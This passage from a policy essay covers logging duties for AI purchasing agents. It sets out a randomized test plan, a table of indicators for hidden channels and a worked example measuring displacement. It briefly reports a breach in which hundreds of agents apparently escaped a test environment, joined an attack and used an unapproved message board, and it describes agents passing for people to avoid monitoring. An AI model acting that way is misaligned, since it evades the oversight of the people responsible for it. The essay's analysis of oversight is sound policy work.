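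That exemption should end if the agent gets out of the test environment. In the Hugging Face breach, about 700 agents took part in the attack and more than 1,200 used an unapproved message board, according to findings by the evaluation organisation METR that Davis Wright Tremaine cites. August would require independent audits of testing environments as well as released products. A duty to report any contact with an outside system seems more proportionate for a small academic project.

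### Agents that no design reaches

Suppose the importer runs an agent on an open-weight model in its own office to analyse sales records and suggest prices. The agent makes no payments, visits no websites and uses no cloud host. The importer may have a legal duty to log it, but no regulated company sees it.

*Right to History* (2026) observes that the AI Act's logging duty seems to assume a central provider, and proposes software that gives users a tamper-evident record of everything an agent does on their own machine. After an accident, this record would help an honest company prove what happened, but a dishonest company wouldn't install the software.

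The same gap exists when a criminal uses a private agent to plan a fraud or write malicious software. The first outside record may not appear until the victim receives a fraudulent email or the attack begins. Police could then investigate, but a monitoring rule would have given them no warning. A regulator should therefore leave such agents out of any claim about how much activity the rule will make visible.

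### A test plan fixed before the rule begins

The baseline should start before the regulator announces the rule, so it covers operators who leave early, as some traders probably did before Europe's dark-pool ban. It should run for at least a year because purchasing is seasonal. It should also record total purchases as well as each channel's share.

The regulator can then introduce the duty for a random half of business customers and extend it to the other half a year later. It should sort customers by size and industry before assigning them to groups, much as the SEC sorted companies for its price-step pilot. Companies with the same owner should go into the same group. Otherwise, a firm with a logged account could send purchases through a sister company's unlogged one.

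If randomising customers is impossible, the regulator could phase in oversight by region or industry. This provides weaker evidence, since a region's economy may change for unrelated reasons. In either case, the regulator should keep collecting data after everyone is covered, because some operators may take more than a year to find a substitute.

Each less visible channel needs its own indicator.

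| Less visible channel | Indicator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private servers | Audits of randomly chosen payments that carry no agent identifier | Companies may lie |
| Undeclared browser agents | Visits to test shops that the regulator runs | Some agents pass for people |
| Resellers and foreign hosts | Business payments to these companies | Unknown resellers don't show up |
| Exempt purchases | Number and value in each size band | Operators may use several identifiers |
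| Agents with token human approval | Approvals per minute | A slow approval can be just as careless |

The regulator should also publish in advance what result would lead it to revise the rule, who will decide, and by when. Once the results arrive, the officials who wrote the rule will be tempted to call almost any figure acceptable, and its opponents to call almost any figure unacceptable.

### A logging duty for purchasing agents, with numbers

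Suppose 10,000 companies buy supplies through agents on monitored services, and a regulator randomly assigns 5,000 of them to a new logging duty. Before the rule, each group makes 100,000 agent purchases a month. The regulator commits to revising the duty if it drives more than 5% of the expected purchases, or 10% of their value, into less visible channels.

A year later, payment firms' records show 50,000 monthly purchases without an agent identifier in the unlogged group and 57,000 in the logged group. Either staff or hidden agents could have made them, so auditors check 1,000 from each group. They find that hidden agents made 4% of the sampled purchases in the unlogged group and 10% in the logged group, which implies totals of about 2,000 and 5,700 a month.

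| Monthly purchases after a year | Unlogged group | Logged group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the original services | 110,000 | 99,000 | −11,000 |
| Agents on other monitored services | 5,000 | 7,000 | +2,000 |
| Hidden agents (estimated) | 2,000 | 5,700 | +3,700 |
| Staff (estimated) | 48,000 | 51,300 | +3,300 |
| All purchases | 165,000 | 163,000 | −2,000 |

Because of the rule, 11,000 purchases were no longer made through the original services. Of these, 2,000 moved to other monitored services and 3,700 to hidden agents. Agents stopped making the other 5,300. Staff took over 3,300 of those, and nobody made the remaining 2,000.

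displacement share = 3,700 / (5,300 + 2,000 + 3,700) ≈ 34%

The rule pushed about 3.4% of the 110,000 expected purchases into unmonitored channels. Accounting only for sampling error in the audits, the figure is probably between 2.3% and 4.5%, below the 5% limit.

The result is different when purchases are measured by value. If expected purchases average $500, they total $55 million a month. If the 3,700 hidden purchases average $3,000, they total $11.1 million, or about 20% of the expected value. That is twice the limit, so the regulator has to revise the duty. It might find that companies were hiding large negotiated contracts, and respond by setting stricter conditions for officials to read those records.

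Purchases in the logged group fell from 100,000 to 99,000 a month, but the unlogged group shows that they would otherwise have grown by 10%. That growth offset nearly all of the departures, so a regulator that looked only at the original services' logs would have wrongly concluded that almost nobody had left.

Splitting purchases could also hide departures by inflating the number of purchases. If the duty applied only above $200 and operators split 1,000 purchases of $1,000 into five equal parts each, the number would rise by 4,000 even though nobody had bought more.

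The regulator could just as easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose a developer releases an excellent open-weight purchasing agent halfway through the year, and each group moves 8,000 purchases a month to private servers. Without the unlogged group for comparison, the regulator would blame the rule for all 8,000.

The audits are the weakest part of the test. If companies in both groups passed off a third of their hidden agents' purchases as the work of staff, the true increase would be 5,550 purchases instead of 3,700. That is just over 5% of the expected total, so the rule would fail on the number of purchases as well as on their value. The regulator could reduce this risk by promising not to fine companies for what they tell the auditors, and by checking some of their answers against server records.
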